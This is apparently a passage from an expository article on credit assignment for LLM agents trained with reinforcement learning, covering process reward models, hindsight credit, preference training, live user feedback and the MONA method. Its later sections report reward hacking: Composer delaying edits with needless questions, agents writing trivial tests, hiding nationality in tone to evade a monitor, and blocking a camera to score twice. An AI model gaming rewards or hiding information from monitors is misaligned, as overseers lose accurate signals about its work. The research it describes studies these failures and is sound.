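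The scores become unreliable when the policy starts to behave differently from the attempts that produced them. In one run, the success rate fell from 82 to 70 per cent while the average step score kept rising. Choudhury trained several scorers on different parts of the data to see whether disagreement between them would reveal the problem, but all their scores rose together. Collecting fresh attempts in each round helps, but it requires running the environment again.

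With few attempts, the estimates can also be too noisy to learn from. Choudhury addressed this with an existing policy, $\mu$, that solved about 65 per cent of tasks, using its advantage to adjust the training targets:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha\,[r(s,a) + \gamma V^\mu(s') - V^\mu(s)]$$

Without the adjustment, success fell from about 64 to 32 per cent before recovering. With $\alpha = 0.5$, it rose steadily to 82 per cent. Choudhury calls this reward shaping, and the bracket contains a difference of potentials. But the guarantee from 1999 doesn't apply, because the policy maximises the bracket at each step instead of its sum over the attempt. At $\alpha = 1$, the method becomes a form of imitation learning.

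A variant called InversePRM needs no verifier. It trains the scorer so that $Q(s,a) - \gamma Q(s',a')$, the part of a step's score that the next step's score doesn't account for, is high for steps in expert demonstrations and low for the learner's steps. After two rounds, the model solved 86.6 per cent of tasks, compared with 63.4 per cent for plain imitation of the same demonstrations.

Xi and colleagues use the name AgentPRM for a different method. Their model learns to predict both the expected reward after each step, which they call promise, and the change from the previous step, which they call progress. They derive the targets with GAE, so they don't need fresh continuations. In their tests, labelling each step from 16 continuations instead used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and gave worse results. But they labelled an action 1 if any of its 16 continuations succeeded, so an action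 with a 10 per cent chance of success would get a 1 about 81 per cent of the time. Averaging the continuations' results, as VinePPO does, would have been a fairer test.

Xi and colleagues mostly used their scorer to guide a search while the agent worked. The search keeps several partial attempts and extends each in several ways, which requires an environment that the developer can copy. Choudhury considers this impractical for agents whose actions have uncertain effects. On WebShop, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters reached 76.0 per cent with the widest search, compared with 57.0 per cent when a model trained to predict final outcomes guided it. In a smaller experiment on two text games, PPO training was also steadier with the scorer than with other reward models.

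Some newer process reward models judge steps directly instead of estimating success rates from attempts. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026), a paper on agents for data analysis, describes two of them. Web-Shepherd scores a web agent's steps against a checklist of subgoals, and SWE-PRM uses a proprietary model to assess a coding agent's work. Neither needs repeated states or hundreds of continuations. However, these scores and assessments don't measure how much a step changes the chance of success, and they need not add up to the outcome.

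## Having a model re-read the finished attempt

Judging a step is often easier once the result is known. A programmer who reads the log of attempt C from the end can see that the edit caused the failure and that opening the error trace was a sensible start. Several methods have a language model, usually the one they are training, judge steps this way. Reading a finished attempt takes far less computation than generating new ones. It also doesn't require states to repeat, so in principle it can assign credit where GiGPO's step scores would all be zero.

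### Hindsight credit and Bayes' rule

Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues gave this idea an exact form in 2019 and called it hindsight credit assignment. For a task that either succeeds or fails, let $G$ stand for success. The policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. Among the attempts that pass through $s$ and go on to succeed, the action has a different probability, $h(a \mid s, G)$. The credit is the ratio of the two:

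$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{h(a \mid s, G)}{\pi(a \mid s)}$$

A ratio above 1 means the action is more common among successful attempts than among all attempts. Three of the four attempts open the trace from S1, including both successful ones, so opening the trace scores 1 / (3/4), or 4/3. D's guess scores 0 because no successful attempt began that way.

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, use Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio for agents. The rule gives

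$$h(a \mid s, G) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)\,P(G \mid s, a)}{P(G \mid s)}$$

and dividing both sides by $\pi(a \mid s)$ leaves

$$\rho(s,a) = \frac{P(G \mid s, a)}{P(G \mid s)}$$

This is the chance of success after the action divided by the chance before it. Opening the trace raises the chance from 1/2 to 2/3, so the ratio is again 4/3. The right edit raises it from 2/3 to 1, a ratio of 3/2. The ratios multiply along an attempt, just as value differences add up. For attempt A the product is 2, which matches the chance doubling from 1/2 to 1.

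With rewards of 0 and 1, $P(G \mid s,a)$ is $Q(s,a)$ and $P(G \mid s)$ is $V(s)$, so the advantage equals $V(s)(\rho - 1)$. For opening the trace, that is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, as before. Exact hindsight credit therefore contains the same information as exact value differences. It is appealing in practice because it depends on how much knowing the result changes the probability of an action, and a language model can output probabilities of actions.

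### Adding the ending to the prompt

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, get the ratio from the model itself, with a method called HCAPO. The model first makes a group of attempts, as in GRPO. The training program then returns to each recorded step, adds the final state to the prompt, and runs the recorded action through the model to read off its probability. The model writes nothing new, so this is much faster than generating text. For an action of $n$ tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_n$, the score is

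$$\pi_{\text{hind}}(a_t) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{5n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_j \mid y_{<j}, s_t, s_{\text{final}})\right)$$

Dividing by $n$ stops long actions from scoring low merely because they are long, and dividing by 5 pulls the scores closer together.

The denominator should be the probability of the same action without knowledge of the ending. Tan and colleagues consider this intractable because an agent can write so many different actions, so they use the average of $\pi_{\text{hind}}$ over all the steps of the attempt instead, and clip the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2. The program multiplies the ratio by the attempt's discounted reward, standardises the result within the group to get a step score, and adds that score to the GRPO advantage with equal weight. In successful attempts it sets negative step scores to zero, so a wasted step gets no bonus but still receives the credit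 GRPO assigns it.

The substitute denominator changes what the ratio measures. Suppose one page of an online shop has only one sensible button to click, and another lists forty products to choose from. The model gives the button a high probability whether or not it has seen how the attempt ended, so clicking it can score higher than choosing the product, even though the product choice decided the purchase.

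HCAPO would overestimate the value of good actions even if its ratio were exact. In the original theory, $Q(s,a)$ is the average of $\rho R$ over all attempts from $s$, including those that took other actions. For opening the trace, the average over all four attempts is (4/3 + 4/3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 2/3, which is correct. HCAPO applies the ratio only to attempts that took the action. The average over A, B and C, which opened the trace, is 8/9. This is too high because their rewards already reflect the benefit of opening it.

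The product is also zero whenever the reward is zero, so the ratio can't separate C's sensible first action from its wrong edit, even though hindsight seemed well suited to doing so.

HCAPO still improved on GRPO by a wide margin. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it solved 91.4 per cent of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8 per cent of WebShop tasks, about 14 and 8 percentage points more than GRPO. It beat GiGPO, which needs no extra pass, by a point or less. The extra pass took about 8 per cent of the training time. Successful shopping also became more direct, with the average WebShop attempt falling to about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO. (The discount may explain part of that, since it gives steps near the end more credit.)

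Tan and colleagues also tested search agents on seven question-answering benchmarks. With the 7-billion-parameter model, they report an average of 48.3 for their method and 47.2 for GiGPO. But the seven scores they list for their method average 47.3, so the two methods performed almost equally well on these tasks.

### Counting instead of prompting

Zhu and colleagues avoid the extra pass altogether. If the environment always responds to an action in the same way, and the chance of success depends only on the current state, then $P(G \mid s,a)$ is simply the value of the next state. The program can estimate it from the attempts it already has. It does this with a graph of the attempts like Gated-BEPO's, using a discount of 0.95. The credit for a step is the logarithm of the ratio:

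$$\ell(s_t, a_t) = \log \hat{V}(s_{t+1}) - \log \hat{V}(s_t)$$

The program raises any estimate below 0.01 to 0.01, because the logarithm of zero is infinite. It then standardises each step's credit across all the steps taken from the same state, and adds the result to the GRPO advantage.

In that comparison, $\log \hat{V}(s_t)$ is the same for every action and cancels out, so GraphHCA ranks actions by the estimated chance of success from the states they lead to. Although the method is based on hindsight, the result is very close to the graph values of the previous section.

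Unlike HCAPO, it can credit a good step in a failed attempt. Opening the trace gets a step score of about +0.58 in A, B and C, while D's guess gets −1.73. Adding GRPO's −1 leaves C's first action at −0.42, which still discourages the action, but less than half as much as GRPO alone would.

The graph calculations took 0.06 per cent of the training time. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, GraphHCA solved 95.7 per cent of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 71.1 for GRPO and 91.0 for GraphGPO's shortest-path method. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the average over transitions with the best transition, the score fell to 90.1, so most of the advantage over GraphGPO seems to come from averaging. With a 3-billion-parameter model given Sokoban puzzles as images, GraphHCA solved 84.0 per cent, compared with 71.1 for GRPO and 81.6 for GraphGPO. But counting works only where states repeat, so GraphHCA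 lacks the main benefit of having a model read the attempt.

### The same action with and without the ending

Like HCAPO, *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses a model pass, but it computes the denominator that HCAPO replaces. It runs each recorded action through the model twice, once with the original prompt and once with the task replaced by an instruction to reach the exact observation that ended the attempt. If the model gives the shop's only sensible button a probability of 0.95 both times, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and clicking the button gets no extra credit for being obvious.

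The program divides each ratio by the attempt's average, clips it to the range HCAPO uses, and multiplies it by the discounted reward. It then compares the result with those of other steps taken from the same or nearly the same state. Failed attempts still get zero, whatever the ratios are.

One test on WebShop, with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, isolates the effect of the denominator. Weighting returns by the hindsight probability alone gave 75.8 per cent success, and the full method gave 79.4. GiGPO, which uses neither, scored 73.8. Some of the improvement over GiGPO may come from a stronger preference for short routes, because RELACE used a discount of 0.6 and GiGPO used 0.95. Five steps before the end, a step receives about 8 per cent of the reward with the lower discount and 77 per cent with the higher one.

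The table gives success rates in per cent for the three methods, each beside the GRPO and GiGPO figures in its own paper.

| Method | Model | ALFWorld: GRPO | ALFWorld: GiGPO | ALFWorld: method | WebShop: GRPO | WebShop: GiGPO | WebShop: method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | 1.5B | 72.8 | 86.7 | 87.0 | 56.8 | 65.0 | 68.5 |
| GraphHCA | 1.5B | 71.1 | 89.5 | 95.7 | 64.1 | 74.2 | 81.3 |
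| RELACE | 1.5B | 77.9 | 90.9 | 96.4 | 71.4 | 73.8 | 79.4 |
| HCAPO | 7B | 77.6 | 90.8 | 91.4 | 66.1 | 72.8 | 73.8 |
| GraphHCA | 7B | 73.4 | 93.8 | 96.9 | 75.4 | 82.0 | 82.4 |
| RELACE | 7B | 83.3 | 94.3 | 97.7 | 75.0 | 78.4 | 82.3 |

The papers report such different baseline scores that their methods can't be ranked against each other. With the smaller model on WebShop, GRPO's reported score ranges from 56.8 to 71.4, and the highest is above HCAPO's score. Within each paper, the gains over GiGPO are much smaller than the gains over GRPO. With the larger model on WebShop, the gains over GiGPO range from 0.4 to 3.9 points.

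### Citations in the model's own summaries

A search agent on a long task can fill its context before it finds an answer. A common remedy is to have the model write a summary and continue from that instead of the full history. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) has the model cite the numbers of the turns that supplied evidence it considers important, and uses these citations to adjust credit.

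A model could exploit this by citing every turn. Yin and colleagues therefore check the citations against the other attempts at the same question, matching searches that return largely the same documents. The rules are as follows:

- If at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a turn, its positive advantage gets the largest boost.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite it, its advantage stays as it was.
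- If at least two failed attempts and no successful ones cite it, its penalty can increase. This extra penalty shrinks during training to allow more exploration.
- Any other cited turn in a successful attempt gets a smaller boost.

Uncited turns keep the advantage GRPO gave them. Suppose A, B and C all cited the error trace, and A and B also cited their edits. The right edit would get the largest boost. Opening the trace would stay at +1 in A and B and −1 in C. The rules would add no doubtful credit, but they would not correct C's penalty for opening the trace either.

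The main test was BrowseComp-Plus, in which an agent answers multi-step questions by searching a fixed collection of documents. Self-Credit beat the strongest other trained agent by 8.5 percentage points with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 5.6 with a 32-billion-parameter one. It beat the untrained models by 37.0 and 36.2 points, though they had no summaries to help them manage long contexts. The test set has only 83 questions, so the gains over other trained agents amount to about seven and five questions. On two sets of web research tasks, GAIA and xBench-DeepSearch, Self-Credit beat the strongest baselines by 4.9 and 4.7 points.

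### Written verdicts

A model can also explain what was wrong with a step. *Towards Efficient Multi-Agent and Temporal Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, 2025) presents RICOL, in which a language model reviews past actions and writes feedback on them. The feedback is added to the policy's prompt, which changes how likely the policy is to take each action in the states it has already visited. RICOL turns those changes into estimated advantages and trains the policy on them. It uses this feedback much as HCAPO uses the ending of an attempt.

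In one test, about 10 attempts with feedback gave advantage estimates as accurate as those from roughly 1,000 attempts without it. This evidence is unusually direct because Chen compared the estimates with known advantages instead of measuring only the trained agent's success. On four tasks in BabyAI, a simple grid world with written instructions, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learned from less than a tenth as many environment steps as a model of the same size trained with PPO. Part of the final performance came from a second training stage that used the real rewards directly.

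A numerical verdict takes less reading but can be too coarse. If a judge chooses a whole number from 1 to 20, many different attempts get the same score. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, use the probability the judge gives to every possible score and compute the average:

$$R(x,\tau) = \sum_{g} p(v_g \mid x, \tau)\,\phi(v_g)$$

Here $x$ is the task, $v_g$ is the token for one score, and $\phi(v_g)$ is its numerical value. A judge that assigns probability 0.6 to a score of 14 and 0.4 to a score of 15 produces 14.4, while an ordinary judge would report 14. Kwok and colleagues also average over repeated judgments and several criteria.

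Gemini 2.5 Flash judged pairs of attempts at the same command-line task, one successful and one failed. It gave the successful attempt the higher score 73.1 per cent of the time with the coarsest scale and 77.5 per cent with a 20-level scale. Combining three criteria gave 78.3 per cent, so the model still misjudged more than one pair in five even though it could read both attempts in full.

The scores also rise as an agent progresses. On robot tasks, their correlation with step order was 0.966. This is weak evidence of good step credit, because a judge that only counted steps would get a correlation of 1. A useful judge has to lower its score when an agent makes a mistake, such as editing the wrong file.

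Using the scores as a reward during training helped more with robot tasks than with reasoning. On LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, it made learning about 1.8 times as sample-efficient as rewarding success alone. On MATH, it made GRPO training of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model about 1.1 times as sample-efficient.

### Rewards for information

When a question has a known answer, a step can earn credit for making that answer more probable to the model. Information Gain-based Policy Optimization (IGPO) applies this idea to agents that gather evidence over several turns. Write $y^*$ for the correct answer and $h_t$ for the context before step $t$. In its simplest form, the information gain is

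$$g_t = p_\theta(y^* \mid h_{t+1}) - p_\theta(y^* \mid h_t)$$

Suppose an agent has to find the birth year of a composer's teacher. Its first search identifies the teacher and raises the probability of the right year from 0.02 to 0.10. Its second search finds a biography and raises the probability to 0.85. The searches get credit equal to these increases, 0.08 and 0.75. If the agent then misreads the biography and answers wrongly, both searches keep their credit, so good steps can be rewarded even in failed attempts.

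Unlike a value difference, this method measures how probable the model finds the answer, which may not match the chance of completing the task. The first search gets little credit even though the second depended on it. A page that mentions the right year for some other reason could also raise the probability. The method also needs a definite answer, which a coding task usually lacks because many different repairs would work.

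### What the ratio measures

A model that re-reads an attempt may favour steps that look like the goal. Tan and colleagues found that in ALFWorld their model readily recognised cleaning an object as useful, but sometimes gave low scores to necessary steps such as walking to the right place or opening a container. To correct this, they averaged each step's score with the next one's, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model from 91.4 to 96.9 per cent, the same as GraphHCA, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model only from 87.0 to 87.2. In a simple game with a key and a door, Chen likewise found that direct verbal judgments identified taking the key as critical but missed the walk towards it. RICOL identified both taking the key and some of the steps towards it.

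The model's estimates can also be wrong about the environment. Suppose it has learned from ordinary text that successful programmers read the documentation first. When the prompt includes the fact that a repair worked, the model assigns a higher probability to reading the documentation. But if the documentation is out of date, attempts that read it may succeed no more often than the rest. A ratio counted from enough real attempts would then be close to 1, while the model's ratio would be above 1, so training would reinforce reading the documentation even though it doesn't help.

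Chakrabarti and Indurthi therefore describe their weights as "retrospective relevance rather than causal contribution". Even counts from real attempts can mislead, as they did when the server logs omitted the warning light. Developers can check either kind of ratio by restarting from selected steps and measuring how often the new continuations succeed, as Kazemnejad and colleagues did for learned critics. Chakrabarti and Indurthi, like Tan and colleagues, instead relied mainly on the trained agents' success rates, which can rise even when much of the credit given to individual steps is wrong.

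## Preferences between attempts and approval of single actions

Nearly all the methods described so far need a verifier that can score a finished attempt, and for many tasks nobody can write one. No program can reliably tell whether an answer to an open question is clear and well supported, but most people can read two answers and say which is better. OpenAI relied on this in WebGPT (2021), a version of GPT-3 that searched the web through text commands and wrote answers with references. The model first learned to use the browser by imitating people. People then compared pairs of finished answers, without grading each search or click. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict their choices and used it to pick the best of several answers.

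### Training directly on preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) applies DPO to whole trajectories.

Suppose a judge prefers attempt $\tau_w$ to attempt $\tau_l$ at the same task $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard description of such choices, makes the probability of this preference depend on the difference in reward:

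$$P(\tau_w \succ \tau_l) = \text{sig}\left(R(\tau_w) - R(\tau_l)\right), \qquad \text{sig}(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of ½, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Now suppose training maximises the average reward minus a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy $\pi^*$ then satisfies

$$R(\tau) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(\tau \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

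The term $Z(x)$ is the same for every attempt at the task, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. A developer can therefore put the model being trained in the place of $\pi^*$ and minimise

$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \text{sig}\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(\tau_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

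This makes the preferred attempt more probable relative to the other. For an agent, the environment's replies have the same probability under both models and cancel, so each logarithm becomes a sum over the model's own outputs. The formula for $R$ assumes that the policy controls the whole attempt. That is true of a written answer, but an agent's requests may time out, so training also credits the agent's outputs for luck in the winning attempt.

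### What a pair trains

Suppose a judge prefers attempt A, which repaired the failing test, to attempt C, which edited the wrong file. Both first open the error trace. If their text is identical up to S2, that text cancels in the subtraction, and training only makes A's edit more likely and C's less likely. A and D differ from the start, so training on that pair raises the probability of everything in A, including opening the trace, relative to D's guess.

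At the start of training, every pair has the same weight. The table shows the direction in which each pair pushes each action.

| Action | A over C | B over C | A over D | B over D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the error trace | 0 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Edits the right function | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +4 |
| Edits the wrong file | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Edits by guesswork | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

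These totals are exactly twice what GRPO gives the same actions, ignoring its division by length. So when rewards are 0 or 1, comparing every success with every failure starts training in the same direction as scoring each attempt against the group. The two methods diverge later because DPO gives less weight to pairs the model already separates well. Preferences are attractive mainly because the judge doesn't have to produce a score.

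The cancellation also requires identical text, and two attempts seldom contain the same thoughts word for word. If A and C had opened the trace after differently worded thoughts, the loss would favour A's wording over C's, even if the difference did not affect the result.

### Learning from the model's own failures

Song and colleagues' method, Exploration-based Trajectory Optimization (ETO), first trains a model to imitate expert trajectories. The model then attempts each training task once. If its reward differs from the expert's, ETO pairs the two attempts and trains the model on them with DPO. The cycle can repeat with new failures.

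The main tests of ETO used a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. Besides WebShop and ALFWorld, they included ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. Its unfamiliar tasks change something important, such as having the model boil lead instead of water. The table gives average rewards on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, familiar | ScienceWorld, unfamiliar | ALFWorld, familiar | ALFWorld, unfamiliar |
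|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Imitation, adding the model's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Imitation, then PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| Imitation, then ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The model seems to have learned something from the failures that it didn't learn from extra successes, especially on unfamiliar science tasks. The comparison with PPO is less informative, because PPO did far better on ALFWorld in Feng and colleagues' later tests with a newer model of similar size. The score of 22.1 therefore probably reflects this set-up more than reinforcement learning itself.

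Most of ETO's pairs compare an expert's attempt with the model's own, and the two usually differ from the first thought. The loss therefore treats the failed attempt as wrong from the beginning, a simplification that Song and colleagues acknowledge. The loss can also fall if the model merely learns to write more like the expert.

The gains didn't last when Song and colleagues repeated the cycle. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, scores rose for two rounds and began to fall in the third. On ALFWorld, the agent did worse after the second and third rounds than after imitation alone. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, since every round uses the same tasks and expert attempts.

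ETO also needs a competent model to start from. Without the imitation stage, preference training on pairs of the untrained model's own better and worse attempts at WebShop lowered its score from 17.9 to 12.5. Training it on its own best attempts instead raised the score to 48.4, and preference training after that raised it to 51.2. The model probably learns little about good attempts from comparing two poor ones.

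### Pairs of single actions

A preference pair can compare single actions instead of whole attempts. Song and colleagues followed the expert's actions up to some step, let the model choose the next action, and used the final reward to decide whether that action was better or worse than the expert's. The loss applied only to these two actions because the text before them was the same.

On WebShop, training on pairs of single actions scored only 8.3 with the settings that had scored 67.4 for pairs of whole attempts. A smaller learning rate and a stronger penalty for drifting raised the score to 62.8, slightly below imitation. Mixing both kinds of pair gave 64.3. Song and colleagues suspect that one final reward is too inaccurate a measure of a single action, since everything after the action also affects the reward.

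Agent Q, a web agent that Pranav Putta and colleagues presented in 2024, addresses this problem with search. On each page, the model proposes several actions and a model acting as a critic ranks them. A tree search then estimates the value of each action from the results of the branches that follow it. Two actions from the same page become a training pair for DPO if their estimates clearly differ. In the failing-test example, a search from S1 would rate opening the trace above guessing, and a search from S2 would rate the right edit above the alternatives. Each estimate uses several results instead of one, but tree search needs an environment that can return to an earlier state.

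### Step rewards from a preference-trained model

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards*, get step credit from preferences between whole attempts, without search. Their method, iStar, trains a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, alongside the policy. In each round, a verifier or a judging model sorts the policy's attempts into better and worse, and $\pi_\phi$ trains on the resulting pairs with the DPO loss. The reference model is the latest snapshot of the policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. The reward for a step is

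$$r_\phi(h_t, a_t) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

where $a_t$ includes the thought. A step scores above zero if training on preferences has made it more probable.

In the four attempts, the pairs with D make opening the trace more likely, and the pairs with C don't change its probability. Opening the trace therefore gets a positive step reward even in C, which failed. In an ideal case, $\pi_\phi$ would produce only the successful attempts, in the same proportions as the policy did. The ratio for opening the trace would then be 4/3, the exact hindsight ratio. A few updates on a few pairs only approximate this, and Zhang classes such ratios as proxies for credit until someone checks them against real continuations.

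The program standardises the step rewards across all steps in the group and adds them to the usual advantage for the whole attempt. With 7-billion-parameter Qwen models and a baseline that averages the other attempts' rewards, iStar raised success from 77.4 to 86.5 per cent on WebShop and from 86.3 to 91.7 per cent on a version of Sokoban shown as images. GiGPO scored 84.1 per cent on WebShop and 85.9 per cent on Sokoban. iStar's lead over GiGPO is clear only on Sokoban, because both methods' WebShop scores varied by about three or four points between training runs.

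In a single run of each variant on WebShop, scoring tokens instead of steps gave 82.0 per cent, compared with 89.1 for the full method. Liu and colleagues think scores for single tokens are too noisy over long attempts. Adding the step rewards to the outcome reward before computing advantages gave 81.3 per cent.

The test closest to a task without a verifier was SOTOPIA, in which two agents with private goals hold a conversation and GPT-4o scores each from 0 to 10 on how far it achieved its goal. On hard scenarios, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, iStar raised GRPO's score from 7.92 to 8.06 when the agent talked to itself and from 6.68 to 7.16 when it talked to GPT-4o. These gains of 0.14 and 0.48 points are about 2 and 7 per cent, not the 14 and 48 per cent that Liu and colleagues report. Because a model gave the scores, they also don't establish that people would find the conversations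 better.

### Users who accept or reject an action

Software companies can collect judgements from customers who are using their products. Tab, a feature of Cursor's code editor, suggests a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. In September 2025, the company described using a policy gradient to train Tab on whether programmers accepted its suggestions.

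The model also has to learn when to suggest nothing. Suppose an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making the suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so speaking up pays only if the programmer has more than a 25 per cent chance of accepting. ZenML's *Online Reinforcement Learning for Code Completion at Scale* describes a threshold of this kind, and a cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours for deploying a model and collecting fresh responses to it. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate, according to Cursor. If the second figure is a relative increase, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01), and the benefit was fewer unwanted ones.

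In March 2026, the company extended the approach to Composer, its coding agent. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe releasing versions of the model to customers and combining their responses into rewards. According to a summary on daily.dev, the company could release a new version every five hours. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. Composer also learned to exploit its reward, as other agents have, by asking unnecessary questions to put off edits.

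*The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, reports that developers still mostly extract feedback from old logs and use it in a later round of training. It argues that live feedback is especially valuable because it concerns what the current agent does on real tasks.

These responses are easy to collect but hard to interpret. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of the Tab method that records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. It therefore counts a programmer who is still reading, or has stepped away, as having rejected the suggestion. Acceptance can also come before a flaw is found, since a programmer may accept code with a security hole that nobody discovers for a year. Measuring whether an edit stays in the code catches mistakes she notices soon, but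 not ones she never notices.

Credit is easy to assign for Tab because each user response follows a single suggestion. If a user complains after Composer has taken forty actions, it's unclear from the complaint which of them caused the trouble, and the user may not know. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) points out that people who can't program find it hard to compare or rate finished software. It therefore trains an agent to ask users about one part of the design at a time and build up a description of the required software from their feedback. The agent learned from simulated users rather than real customers.

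### Approval without later rewards

A programmer who accepts a suggestion usually hasn't run it yet and is judging only whether it looks like a good idea. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes relying on such judgements and giving an action no credit for later results.

The aim is to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means scoring well in a way the reward's designers did not intend. In the multi-step form, an early action sets up a later one, and neither would achieve the high score alone. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and then pass it with bad code. If the overseer doesn't notice, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the first step with the reward from the second.

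Ordinary training looks for the action that maximises all rewards from that step onward:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left(r(s_t, a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k>t} \gamma^{k-t}\, r_k\right]\right)$$

MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, replaces the sum over later rewards with an approval score:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \left(r^I(s_t, a) + r^A(s_t, a)\right)$$

The immediate reward is $r^I$. The approval, $r^A$, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what happens next. The agent can still learn long plans, but only through steps that the overseer approves one at a time.

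In the four attempts, an overseer who approves of reading error messages would approve equally of opening the trace in A, B and C, so C's first action would no longer be penalized for the mistake that followed. The test result would still count in judging the edit, which leads directly to it. If the edit came ten steps before the test, the overseer would have to judge it without the result.

### Tests with and without the longer horizon

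Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods received the same rewards, so the comparison isolates the effect of crediting earlier actions for later rewards.

In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then code to pass them. Another model graded whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as a set that all had the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and higher on good tests that it hadn't seen. The set-up was somewhat artificial, because the prompt told the agent to be a bad programmer so that it would have room to improve.

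In the second experiment, the same model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then made decisions from the rewritten text. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinary agent learned to signal nationality through tone, describing identical finances with more doubt for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score fell sharply when the researchers changed only the nationality on the application. The MONA agent's score didn't change, and was about the best possible without information about nationality.

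The approval itself contributed little to this result. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the shorter horizon helps, but weak evidence that an overseer's approval can guide an agent.

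The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box falling in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and collect the reward twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that ordinary PPO training led to this trick in 91.5 per cent of cases, while MONA never did and produced the intended behaviour 99.9 per cent of the time. However, the approval came from a program that had already computed the right behaviour, and real overseers usually don't know it in advance.

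### Why approval must not use outcomes

A developer might try to improve the approval by checking what an action leads to. Farquhar and colleagues did this in the loan task by passing each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the decision model and using the result as approval. The hidden signals came back because the rewriting agent learned to adjust its tone to influence the frozen model.

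This rules out many of the step scores in the previous two sections, including averages of fresh continuations and judgements by a model that has read the ending. These scores measure an action's effect more accurately, so they also reward a trick that works. Approval can go wrong even when it doesn't use outcomes. For example, if approval comes from a prediction market on the loan agent's score, traders might notice the hidden signal and approve of it because it predicts a high score.

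MONA also leaves the agent an incentive to make each single action look good. In the programming task, the agent could still write code that merely lists the expected answer to every test. Farquhar and colleagues recommend making each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and combining MONA with other ways of catching bad single actions.

### Plans that the overseer cannot see

An agent trained with MONA doesn't learn good plans that the overseer fails to recognise. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a 37th move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA would have had great difficulty finding this move, because an overseer scoring moves in advance would probably have given it a low score.

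This example supports outcome rewards, because if an agent is to become better than the people who train it, some of its best actions will look wrong to them, and only the result can show otherwise. A model's approval can also be mistaken. Kwok and colleagues' judge sometimes picked the wrong attempt even after reading both in full. Another objection to relying on approval of single actions is that people judge better when they see outcomes. Liang and colleagues (2025) show raters a simulation of what an assistant's advice would lead to, to make them less likely to reward flattery.

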